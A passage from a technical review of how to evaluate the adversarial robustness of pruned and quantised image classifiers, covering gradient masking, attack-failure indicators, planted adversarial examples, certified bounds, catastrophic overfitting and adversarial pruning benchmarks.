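Researchers can overlook these signs in their own results. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained uncompressed networks with a new loss function and reported that the networks passed three checks for gradient masking. But both warning signs were present in their SVHN results with a budget of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM left 17.1 per cent accuracy, while three iterative attacks left 17.6, 21.0 and 26.0 per cent. The attack that left 26.0 per cent, which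 uses momentum, left only 16.2 per cent when it was computed on another network and transferred.

If more iterations don't lower accuracy any further, the attack may have converged, or it may have a zero gradient and never change the image. The result is more reassuring if accuracy fell a long way before levelling off.

Accuracy should fall to zero when the attack budget is unlimited, because the attacker can replace each image with one from another class. A budget of half the pixel range is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. The network then gives every image the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy is at most 10 per cent. It is also suspicious if accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' network kept 34.3 per cent accuracy under the momentum attack at a budget of 0.04, and 32.4 per cent at a budget five times as large.

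Random search should find fewer errors than a gradient attack, because few of the thousands of possible directions lead to one. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. If any of them fools the model on an image where the gradient attack found no error, the gradient attack missed one.

### Why passing the checks proves little

Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence can probably pass every item on their checklist. Most of these checks compare one attack with another, and both may be weak. Gomes's figures show the problem. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, except in the column without a limit. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs.

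| Training method | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | SPSA (%) | PGD, no limit (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM at 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 4.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 |

Feature Scatter, a variant of adversarial training, shows almost no sign that PGD is failing. PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM does, and without a limit it fools the network on every image. SPSA lowers accuracy half a point more than PGD, but that difference is meaningless because SPSA appears to have been run on only 100 images and PGD on 200. Yet AutoAttack lowers accuracy by another 28.5 points. The only sign of the failure is that doubling the budget reduces accuracy under PGD from 67.5 to just 61.5 per cent, while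 the network trained with PGD falls from 29.5 to 8.0 per cent.

Gomes identified six networks as masking their gradients, and five of them passed the check without a budget limit. Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks also passed the budget check, but rescaling the logits later exposed their gradient masking.

### Indicators of attack failure

Another approach is to look for faults in the attack's own search. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, defined six faults, each with an automatic test and a remedy:

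| Fault | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the derivative of the faulty component, as the straight-through estimator does |
| Noisy loss | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over many random draws |
| Discarded success | The final image does not fool the model, but an earlier one did | Keep the best image found |
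| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Wrong target | The example fools a substitute but not the real model | Include every component of the real model in the attack |
| Dead end | The attack fails even without a budget limit | Change the loss |

For example, suppose an attack lowers its loss from 5.0 to 1.0, and the loss was 1.2 ten steps before the end. The last ten steps produced 0.2 of the 4.0 reduction, or 5 per cent, so the attack needed more steps.

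Pintor and colleagues found the discarded-success fault in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. The fault can bias a comparison even when both networks are attacked with the same code. If the loss is smooth, the last image is usually close to the most harmful one. If the output jumps, as it can in a quantised network, the attack may find an adversarial example and then move on to an image that doesn't fool the network. This happened on 23 per cent of images for k-winners-take-all, the defence with a discontinuous output.

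When the published evaluations of seven defences were repeated on 100 images each, every one triggered at least one indicator of attack failure. Fixing the attacks lowered accuracy from between 32 and 95 per cent to between 0 and 9 per cent. The gradient was unusable for defensive distillation, and attacking the logits instead of the probabilities cut accuracy from 95 to 1 per cent. No indicator triggered on an undefended network or on an adversarially trained one that kept 48 per cent accuracy.

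The indicators can also give doubtful warnings. On six more recent defences, Auto-PGD without a budget limit failed on at least two of the ten images tried, and Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. For one of these defences, the network trained with extra unlabelled images, Auto-PGD failed on three or four of the ten. But when Gomes attacked that network using ordinary PGD without a limit, its accuracy fell to zero. Auto-PGD's failures may therefore come from how it behaves without a limit, and do not necessarily mean that it works badly at 8/255.

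The absence of an alarm also doesn't prove that an attack worked, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge. The tests have an obvious gap for quantised networks. The straight-through estimator replaces the gradient with a nonzero substitute, which passes the test for a usable gradient even if it points the wrong way.

### Planting adversarial examples

When an attack fails on an image, we usually don't know whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, solved this by altering the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists. For each test image, the procedure is:

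1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget, and one or more points on its edge.
2. Run them through every layer of the network except the last, and record the results.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original image and the inner points, and another label to the edge points. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the old ones. Otherwise, the change could remove masking caused by large logits.
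5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the altered network.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so a good attack should succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues require success on at least 95 per cent of images. They also test random points, using about as many as the attack makes queries. If random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is good. They recommend starting with a very hard version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random guessing.

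In a study of thirteen published defences, the original attacks on eleven of them failed the test. One of these attacks found the planted examples on only 4 per cent of images. Its code let the network's normalisation layers change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the success rate to 100 per cent. The corrected attack also reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15 per cent to 1 per cent or less.

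The two flawed evaluations that passed the test were those of the mixed-precision ensemble EMPIR and of Feature Scatter. The attack in EMPIR's evaluation pushed images away from the label the ensemble predicted instead of the correct label, so if the ensemble was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this mistake because the altered network is always right on the original image. In Feature Scatter's evaluation, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random guessing succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time.

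The failures an attack finds are still valid if the attack has a low score. Four of the improved attacks broke the defences they targeted but scored below 95 per cent, so stronger attacks may exist.

A researcher should run this test on both the compressed model and its baseline, at the same level of difficulty. If the attack succeeds 99 per cent of the time on the baseline and 70 per cent on the compressed model, there is little reason to trust a measured gain in robustness. However, the 29-point gap does not estimate the difference in slack, because planted examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. If the compressed model rounds the values in its last layer, the replacement layer should round them too.

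### Measuring the degree of masking

Gomes tried to measure the degree of masking. The two metrics that worked best use cosine similarity. One compares the perturbation from a single FGSM step with that from ten steps of PGD. The two point in similar directions if the gradient at the original image is a good guide. The other compares PGD's perturbations from one iteration to the next, and it is low when the attack keeps changing direction.

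At a budget of 8/255, the FGSM–PGD similarity was 0.72 for the network adversarially trained with PGD and 0.70 for HYDRA, an adversarially trained and pruned network. It was 0.48 for Feature Scatter and 0.07 for the network trained with FGSM at 16/255. Three undefended networks also scored low, between 0.06 and 0.29, even though PGD succeeded against them on every image.

A low similarity is therefore not enough to show that PGD has failed. The metric is less useful for most compressed models because their ordinarily trained baselines already have low scores. It is more informative for adversarially trained networks. These should preferably have the same architecture, since Gomes warns that scores may depend on it.

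### Bounds from both sides

The checks so far can reveal slack but can't limit how much remains. A certificate can. It is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer on a particular image. Let $L(f)$ be the share of test images that network $f$ classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists. Then

$$L(f) \le R(f) \le R_A(f),$$

so the true robust accuracy lies between what a verifier can prove and what an attack fails to break. For a baseline $b$ and a compressed model $c$, this gives

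$$L(c)-R_A(b) \;\le\; R(c)-R(b) \;\le\; R_A(c)-L(b).$$

Two invented examples show how much depends on the width of the intervals:

| | Baseline (%) | Compressed model (%) | True difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow intervals | 30 to 35 | 38 to 44 | +3 to +14 |
| Wide intervals | 30 to 42 | 35 to 44 | −7 to +14 |

With the narrow intervals, the compressed model is more robust on these images, because its lowest possible accuracy is above the baseline's highest. With the wide intervals, either model could be more robust, even though both of the compressed model's bounds are higher. To settle the order, the researcher can use a slower verifier or a stronger attack on the undecided images, which are 12 per cent of the test set for the baseline and 9 per cent for the compressed model, until the intervals no longer overlap.

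Comparing only certified accuracies repeats the mistake of comparing only accuracies under attack, because the verifier may work better on one network than on the other. A certified accuracy of 35 per cent for the compressed model and 30 per cent for the baseline therefore does not show that the compressed model is more robust. Certificates also apply only to the images tested, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so the comparison is still subject to sampling error.

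The main obstacle to verification is the amount of computation it requires. Carlini and colleagues note that exact verification is often infeasible even for networks of modest size, and that many faster methods work only on networks designed for them. But if an attack reduces accuracy to zero, no certificate is needed, because the true robust accuracy on those images must also be zero.

### Exact verification of quantised networks

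A proof about a full-precision network does not automatically apply to its quantised version, because rounding changes the function the network computes. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) therefore verified the integer arithmetic that a quantised network performs. They translated it, bit by bit, into a logical formula and had a solver search for an allowed perturbation that changes the predicted label. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust on that image.

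In one study of a small MNIST classifier, robustness did not consistently rise or fall with the number of bits. A network can resist every allowed perturbation of an image at one bit width, fail at a higher one, and resist again at an even higher one. Methods designed for full-precision networks also often gave wrong answers about the quantised versions.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" when a value is at least 0.70, and an attacker can lower that value from 0.80 to 0.72. At full precision the attack fails. Now store the threshold with a limited number of bits after the binary point:

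| Bits after the point | Stored threshold | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Fails |
| 2 | 0.75 | Succeeds |
| 3 | 0.75 | Succeeds |
| 4 | 0.6875 | Fails |

A researcher who verifies the 4-bit version of a network can't assume that the 3-bit version is equally robust, or that adding bits always helps. But erratic results on individual images can average out to a steady trend over a whole test set.

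### Does pruning alone add robustness?

Three papers claim that pruning makes networks more robust without adversarial training. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported that moderate sparsity improved robustness and extreme sparsity reduced it. They tested with FGSM and two iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The iterative attacks make the evidence stronger than FGSM results alone would be, but as Pavlitska and colleagues noted, the paper has no PGD results. It also predates AutoAttack.

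Jordao and Pedrini tested their pruned networks with one-step FGSM. An FGSM result alone neither establishes nor refutes a gain. Running PGD and AutoAttack on the same pruned and unpruned networks would be an obvious next step.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) makes the most recent claim. Its method prunes networks trained on images from several sources, such as photographs and cartoons. It tends to remove weights whose gradients have different signs for different sources, since those weights may encode features specific to one source. The remaining weights are left unchanged, so retraining them can't explain a gain, although choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training.

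Sazdar and colleagues compared a dense ResNet-50 with an 80 per cent sparse version. On PACS, a set of pictures in four styles, the two had almost the same clean accuracy on familiar styles, 95.98 and 96.19 per cent. Their accuracies under attack were:

| Budget | Dense, FGSM (%) | Sparse, FGSM (%) | Dense, PGD (%) | Sparse, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 91.69 | 94.48 | 81.04 | 91.37 |
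| 1/255 | 87.02 | 92.46 | 64.98 | 84.98 |
| 2/255 | 80.49 | 88.37 | 35.52 | 69.32 |
| 4/255 | 72.51 | 81.62 | 15.67 | 40.67 |
| 8/255 | 65.12 | 71.45 | 5.66 | 12.41 |

This is stronger evidence than a single FGSM result. The budgets are small enough to reveal differences between ordinarily trained networks, PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM throughout, and accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows. On OfficeHome, another multi-source image dataset, the sparse network was also more accurate under PGD at 2/255 (34.49 against 19.11 per cent), despite lower clean accuracy.

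The sparse network's larger lead under PGD than under FGSM could mean that it is intrinsically more resistant, as Sazdar and colleagues suggest, or that PGD works less well on it. At 2/255, replacing FGSM with PGD lowers accuracy by 45 points on the dense network and by 19 on the sparse one. The sparse network's loss may be closer to linear, which would make FGSM's single step nearly as effective as PGD, or PGD may be getting stuck.

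PGD used only five steps at the two smallest budgets and ten at the others. At 8/255, even the dense network kept 5.66 per cent accuracy, while Gomes's undefended networks, on a different dataset, fell to zero under 25 steps. The attack had therefore probably not converged on either the dense or the sparse network. For the sparse network's 34-point lead at 2/255 to be entirely false, PGD must have missed existing adversarial examples for at least 34 per cent of the images. That is a large share but a possible one, since PGD missed them for at least 34.5 per cent of the images on Gomes's adversarial-interpolation network.

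The robustness experiments include no AutoAttack, black-box attack or transfer attack. A longer PGD run with restarts and the DLR loss would show whether the sparse network keeps its lead. Testing the sparse network on adversarial examples generated against the dense network would also help, because the sparse network uses a subset of the same weights.

These experiments also test only one pruning method at one sparsity, so they can't show whether a gain comes from sparsity in general or from the particular weights removed. Magnitude pruning would be a poor control at 80 per cent sparsity, where its accuracy on unfamiliar PACS styles falls to 46.92 per cent. At 60 per cent sparsity its accuracy is 82.31 per cent, close to the dense network's 84.38 per cent, so attacking networks pruned by each method at that level would be a fairer test.

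## Re-evaluating adversarially trained and adversarially pruned networks

Adversarial training can make a network much more robust, and many researchers have combined it with pruning to get a network that is both small and hard to fool. However, adversarial training also makes robustness harder to test, because it adjusts the weights to resist a particular attack, and a later test with that attack partly measures how well the network has adapted to it.

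### Why the training attack is a biased test

In place of the worst allowed perturbation, adversarial training uses the perturbation $\delta_A$ that some attack $A$ finds, and solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(x+\delta_A(x,\theta),\, y;\, \theta\big)\Big].$$

The perturbation depends on the weights as well as the image, so training can lower this loss in two ways. It can move the decision boundary out of reach of every allowed perturbation, which raises true robust accuracy. It can also reshape the loss surface so that $A$ ends up at a harmless point, which only raises attack slack. The training loss doesn't distinguish between the two. An ordinarily trained baseline wasn't trained against $A$, so testing both networks with $A$ favours the adversarially trained one.

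If a single pixel has brightness 100 and the attack budget is 8, FGSM takes one step of the full size, so it tries only 92 or 108. A network that is right at 92, 100 and 108 but wrong at 104 withstands FGSM but isn't robust, because a change within the budget still fools it.

PGD visits many more points, so it is harder to evade in this way, but a test that uses only PGD can still overestimate robustness. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained a small MNIST network against 40-step PGD, pruned and retrained it, then tested it with FGSM and PGD. Over five runs, accuracy under PGD averaged 91.17 per cent without pruning and 89.59 per cent with 80 per cent of the weights removed. They conclude that pruning has little effect on robustness. The 1.6-point difference is about 2.2 standard errors, so it could be a small real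 loss or chance. If retraining made PGD less effective against the pruned network, the true loss is larger than measured. Running AutoAttack on the same networks would help to check this.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained against a one-step attack can suddenly lose all its resistance to iterative attacks, which *Fast is better than free* (2020) called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed around epoch 13, just as accuracy under FGSM jumped. Anyone monitoring only FGSM would have seen an improvement. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) attributes catastrophic overfitting to the network learning a function that fits the FGSM examples but behaves unpredictably on other perturbations. The network that Gomes trained with FGSM at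 16/255 fits this pattern, since PGD defeated it on every image.

One remedy, R-FGSM, starts from a random point within the budget and takes a step 1.25 times the budget. According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), this prevents the collapse only at moderate budgets. Another remedy, N-FGSM, draws its starting point from a range twice as wide and leaves out the final projection.

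Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, tested both with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The networks were PreActResNet-18s, a variant of ResNet-18, and each figure is an average over three random seeds:

| Training attack | 8/255 (%) | 12/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-FGSM, one step | 43.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM, one step | 44.43 | 30.32 | 19.06 |
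| PGD, two steps | 42.97 | 28.63 | 18.52 |
| PGD, 10 or 20 steps | 46.95 | 33.30 | 22.29 |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, training with R-FGSM is less than 4 points behind the much slower training with 10 or more steps, but at 12/255 it produces networks with no robustness.

Network size and training length also matter. At 8/255, R-FGSM training gave a larger network, WideResNet-34, 0.00 per cent robust accuracy. PreActResNet-18 had the same result when Lin trained it for 200 epochs. On CIFAR-100, the three PreActResNet-18 runs at 8/255 averaged 7.98 per cent with a standard deviation of 11.91, which implies that one run ended near 22 per cent and the other two near zero. Training with two PGD steps can also fail. On SVHN, its robust accuracy averaged 20.68 per cent at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 18.56, and 0.02 per cent at 12/255.

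This is a particular danger when comparing compressed networks with their baselines, because the two usually differ in size and often in length of training. Suppose a researcher trains a large network and a small one with R-FGSM, and only the large one collapses. The small network will be more robust, perhaps by 40 points, and a stronger attack will confirm the gap. But the gap results from a failed training run, and it would probably close if the researcher trained both networks with N-FGSM or PGD.

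Clean accuracy does not reveal a collapse in adversarial robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a WideResNet trained with plain FGSM at 12/255 had 80.23 per cent clean accuracy and zero accuracy under AutoAttack. The same network trained with N-FGSM had 62.56 per cent clean accuracy but kept 30.17 per cent under AutoAttack. To catch a collapse with little extra compute, *Fast is better than free* suggests running PGD on a small batch of training images throughout training and stopping when accuracy under PGD collapses.

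### A network that resists PGD without having trained on it

PGD can also fail badly against a network that has never trained on PGD examples. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared adversarial training with methods designed for random perturbations. One of these methods minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share of the perturbations drawn. With 20 random perturbations of an image and a share of 10 per cent, CVaR is the average of the two highest losses.

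These are some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | Carlini–Wagner, 20 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 41.79 | 33.45 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 50.86 | 49.46 | 49.18 | 46.34 |
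| TRADES | 83.34 | 54.09 | 53.15 | 50.84 | 48.99 |
| MART | 82.26 | 54.83 | 53.84 | 49.63 | 46.94 |

AutoAttack shows that the CVaR network has no robustness. Under 20-step PGD, it had seemed a reasonable compromise, with 6 points more clean accuracy than the PGD-trained network and about two thirds of its robustness. The PGD results alone were reason to doubt that robustness. Doubling the number of steps lowered the CVaR network's accuracy by 8 points and the PGD-trained network's by only 1.4, so PGD had clearly not converged on the CVaR network.

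The CVaR network does resist random noise. When it classifies an image correctly, it also correctly classifies 98.67 per cent of random perturbations of up to 0.03.

The choice of attack also affects comparisons among the networks that keep some robustness. MART's lead over PGD training is 4.0 points under ten-step PGD but only 0.6 points under AutoAttack.

### Mismatched norms and budgets

Two adversarially trained networks may have been trained for different threat models. For example, one threat model may limit the change to each value of an image to 8/255, while another limits the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation to 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean size of about 1.74, which exceeds the second limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 meets the second limit but is almost 16 times the first. A network can therefore be robust under one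 threat model and weak under the other.

Suppose a researcher adversarially trains a parent network with the per-pixel limit, then prunes it and fine-tunes it with the Euclidean one. The parent will have an advantage in a per-pixel test and the pruned network in a Euclidean test, regardless of how pruning affected robustness. The simplest solution is to train both networks with the same norm. If both are already trained, the researcher should test each under both norms and report all four results.

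Different training budgets cause a similar problem, because training for a larger budget usually lowers clean accuracy. With one of Lin's own methods, clean accuracy was 80.56 per cent for a budget of 8/255, 71.15 for 12/255 and 61.84 for 16/255. If the baseline was trained at 12/255 and the compressed model at 8/255, the budgets alone could explain a difference of several points in clean accuracy. A test at only one of those budgets may also favour the network that was trained for it.

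### The adversarial pruning benchmark

Adversarial pruning tries to remove weights without losing the robustness gained by adversarial training. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial pruning*, surveyed more than 50 papers and found 26 such methods. Fifteen prune after training, six before it and five during it. Four of them matter most here:

- HYDRA learns an importance score for every weight of an adversarially trained network, keeps the weights with the highest scores, and fine-tunes the result.
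- HARP does the same but also learns how much to prune each layer.
- RADMM alternates between lowering the adversarial loss and pushing the weights towards the required sparsity, then removes the smallest weights.
- FlyingBird prunes during adversarial training. It removes small weights, restores removed weights that have large gradients, and adjusts the sparsity of each layer as it goes.

The original evaluations were often weak. Piras and colleagues count only nine of the 26 methods as tested with AutoAttack (their table marks ten), although some are older than AutoAttack. Three papers used fewer than ten PGD iterations, and only the HYDRA paper reported robustness at several budgets.

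Piras and colleagues found usable code for eleven methods, though their results name only ten. They used it to train new pruned networks, with ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They removed 90, 95 or 99 per cent of individual weights, or 50, 75 or 90 per cent in the versions that remove whole filters. That makes 168 combinations, of which 14 have no result because training failed. They attacked every network with AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set. These are the accuracies under attack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after pruning individual weights:

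| Method | 90% sparse (%) | 95% sparse (%) | 99% sparse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 |
| HARP | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 |
| PwoA | 45.35 | 41.25 | 28.95 |
| RADMM | 43.68 | 42.56 | 37.21 |
| RobustBird | 43.35 | 44.60 | 37.08 |
| HYDRA | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 |
| TwinRep | 42.93 | 41.47 | 36.10 |
| Li20 | 41.31 | 39.29 | 31.37 |
| MAD | 41.10 | 38.96 | 29.26 |
| RST | 14.31 | 16.76 | 15.16 |

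HARP and FlyingBird are the only methods that keep more than 40 per cent at 99 per cent sparsity, and they do so on VGG-16 as well. At 95 per cent sparsity FlyingBird is 0.4 points more robust than HARP on ResNet-18, but its clean accuracy is 6 points lower (77.42 against 83.38 per cent).

The benchmark gives one figure for each setting, with no spread between training runs, so small leads may be due to chance. On SVHN, FlyingBird's ResNet-18 scored 39.81 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity, 47.43 at 95 and 41.80 at 99. Removing more weights is unlikely to have added 7.6 points of robustness, so at least one of these runs probably went unusually well or badly. Piras and colleagues also had trouble adapting several methods to SVHN, and they base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

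### Published PGD figures and new AutoAttack figures

Piras and colleagues compared their results with figures from the original papers that had been measured only with PGD. The new figures were lower every time, by between 1.70 and 6.37 points. These are the comparisons for ResNet-18 with about 90 per cent of individual weights removed:

| Method | Published, PGD (%) | New, AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) |
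|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep | 49.30 | 42.93 | 6.37 |
| RobustBird | 49.09 | 43.35 | 5.74 |
| FlyingBird | 50.97 | 46.49 | 4.48 |
| RADMM (published at 93.75% sparsity) | 47.00 | 43.68 | 3.32 |

Piras and colleagues treat the gaps as overestimates of robustness in the original papers, but the attack is not the only thing that changed. If $f_{\text{old}}$ is the network in the original paper and $f_{\text{new}}$ is the retrained one, the gap is

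$$\big[R_{\text{PGD}}(f_{\text{old}})-R_{\text{AA}}(f_{\text{old}})\big]+\big[R_{\text{AA}}(f_{\text{old}})-R_{\text{AA}}(f_{\text{new}})\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the stronger attack, and the second is the difference between the two networks, which can be large. When Piras and colleagues tried to reproduce the published CIFAR-10 results, they fell short by about 5 points for MAD and about 15 for RST.

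Mismatched sparsity also affects the second bracket. RADMM's published network had 93.75 per cent sparsity and the new one 90 per cent. The new network keeps more weights, which should help it, so the mismatch probably makes the gap too small. The smallest gap overall, 1.70 points, is between two networks mismatched in this way.

PRBench ran both attacks on the same networks, which isolates the effect of the attack. For six kinds of adversarial training on an unpruned ResNet-18, accuracy was 3.1 to 6.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. A stronger attack could therefore plausibly explain most of Piras and colleagues' gaps. But because PGD overestimates the robustness of unpruned networks by similar amounts, the gaps don't show that it overestimates the robustness of pruned networks more. Testing that would require running both attacks on each pruned network and its parent.

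### Final robustness and loss from the parent

Methods that prune after training start from different parent networks, some more robust than others. This table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with losses in percentage points.

| Method | Parent (%) | 90% sparse (%) | Loss | 99% sparse (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48 | 45.40 | 4.08 | 45.50 | 3.98 |
| PwoA | 49.48 | 45.35 | 4.13 | 28.95 | 20.53 |
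| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 | 3.58 | 38.80 | 8.12 |
| RADMM | 44.42 | 43.68 | 0.74 | 37.21 | 7.21 |
| MAD | 43.50 | 41.10 | 2.40 | 29.26 | 14.24 |

At 90 per cent sparsity, HARP produces the most robust network of the five, while RADMM loses the least robustness. HARP is the better choice for use because its final robustness and clean accuracy are both higher than RADMM's, but the loss in robustness better measures how much damage pruning did. HARP's lead over RADMM shrank from 5.1 points before pruning to 1.7 points after.

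The difference between parent networks can also explain HARP's 2.1-point lead over HYDRA at 90 per cent sparsity, since HARP's parent was already 2.6 points ahead. At 99 per cent sparsity, HARP leads by 6.7 points, which is more than that difference can explain.

PwoA, which fine-tunes by distilling from the parent, started from the same parent as HARP, so comparing these two is fairer. They are equally robust at 90 per cent sparsity, but at 99 per cent HARP is more than 16 points ahead.

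The drop in robust accuracy from the parent also includes the effect of fine-tuning. HARP's clean accuracy rose from 81.30 to 83.38 per cent while its robust accuracy fell. On the TRADES curve for a dense ResNet-18, a similar rise in clean accuracy comes with a drop of about 1.4 points in robust accuracy. Part of HARP's 4.1-point drop may therefore be a shift from robust to clean accuracy, unrelated to the missing weights. Fine-tuning the unpruned parent in the same way would show how large that part is.

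### Simple pruning with better layer sparsities

Piras and colleagues suggest that HARP and FlyingBird do well because they choose a suitable sparsity for each layer. Some layers have few weights to spare. The first layer of a typical ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 1,728 weights in 64 filters. If a method removes 99 per cent of the weights in every layer, only 17 remain in this one, and at least 47 of its filters have none.

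To test the idea cheaply, they took plain magnitude pruning and added LAMP, a formula that sets the sparsity of each layer at no extra training cost:

| CIFAR-10 network and sparsity | Plain magnitude pruning (%) | With LAMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 90% | 39.69 | 42.19 |
| ResNet-18, 95% | 37.57 | 39.94 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 30.04 | 36.98 |
| VGG-16, 90% | 35.54 | 40.12 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 32.47 | 37.81 |
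| VGG-16, 99% | 27.52 | 33.07 |

The rule for ranking weights stays the same, so the gains of 2.4 to 6.9 points are good evidence that the distribution of sparsity across layers matters. HARP's advantage over HYDRA is weaker evidence, because the two were also pruned from different parent networks.

On ResNet-18 at 99 per cent sparsity, magnitude pruning with LAMP scores higher than five of the ten methods in the benchmark: TwinRep, Li20, MAD, PwoA and RST. RADMM and RobustBird beat it by only about 0.2 and 0.1 points. The 0.9-point lead over TwinRep could be chance, and the wins over MAD and RST count for less because the benchmark's versions of both performed worse than the published ones. At 90 and 95 per cent sparsity, LAMP beats only three methods. It is still a strong enough control that a new pruning method should have to beat it, but Piras and colleagues found that papers on complex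 methods rarely compare them even with plain magnitude pruning.

### The leader changes with the budget

Piras and colleagues also plotted robustness curves for HARP, HYDRA and FlyingBird on CIFAR-10, using HO-FMN to tune the attack for each pruned network. HARP was the most robust at small perturbation budgets and HYDRA at large ones. FlyingBird typically led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the budget most papers use.

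HARP leads at small budgets partly because it has the highest clean accuracy of the three, and robust accuracy at a budget of zero equals clean accuracy. HYDRA's lead at large budgets needs more checking because the curves come from a single kind of attack. Running AutoAttack at one or two larger budgets would test it. If the curves really do cross, a ranking at 8/255 is a poor guide for anyone who expects stronger or weaker attacks.

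### S2AP

Methods that use importance scores can be unstable. Suppose four weights have scores of 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10, and the method keeps two. Raising the third score by 0.02 changes which weights survive. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, try to find scores for which such small shifts do little harm. Their method can be added to HARP, HYDRA and other score-based methods, and it solves

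$$\min_s \; \max_{\|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|} \; \hat{\mathcal{L}}\big(\theta\odot M(s+z,k)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the list of scores, and the mask $M$ keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the loss on adversarial examples. The shift $z$ changes the scores in each layer $l$ by at most a small fraction $\gamma$ of their overall size. Each training step has four parts:

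1. Attack the current pruned network with PGD.
2. Shift the scores in the direction that raises the loss fastest, within the limit.
3. Compute the gradient at the shifted scores and use it to update them.
4. Take the shift away again.

On CIFAR-10, S2AP was tested with HARP and HYDRA on three networks at four sparsities. Training used ten-step PGD, while all the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack at 8/255, so the test did not just repeat the training attack. The paper describes gains of up to 2 points in every setting, but its results show gains in 23 of 24 settings, averaging 0.7 points, with a maximum of 1.31. S2AP lost 0.27 points in the other setting.

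Many of these gains are too small to be convincing alone. For HYDRA on ResNet-18 at 90 per cent sparsity, accuracy rose from 46.76 to 47.27 per cent, with spreads of 1.34 and 1.09 points. If those are standard deviations over three runs, the gain is about half its standard error. But 23 gains out of 24 would be very unlikely if S2AP made no difference.

It is less clear which part of S2AP is responsible, because it also changes the fine-tuning. After pruning, it fine-tunes the network with adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the remaining weights to withstand small harmful shifts. The original HARP and HYDRA don't do this. To separate the two changes, Piras, Zhao and colleagues also measured robustness before fine-tuning. S2AP's choice of weights was better in 39 of 48 settings across CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but the advantage before fine-tuning often differed greatly from the final gain:

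| CIFAR-10 setting | Gain before fine-tuning (points) | Gain after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, HARP, 99% sparse | +12.19 | +0.66 |
| VGG-16, HYDRA, 99% sparse | +9.13 | +0.85 |
| ResNet-18, HARP, 95% sparse | −0.61 | +1.21 |
| VGG-16, HARP, 95% sparse | −1.08 | +0.93 |

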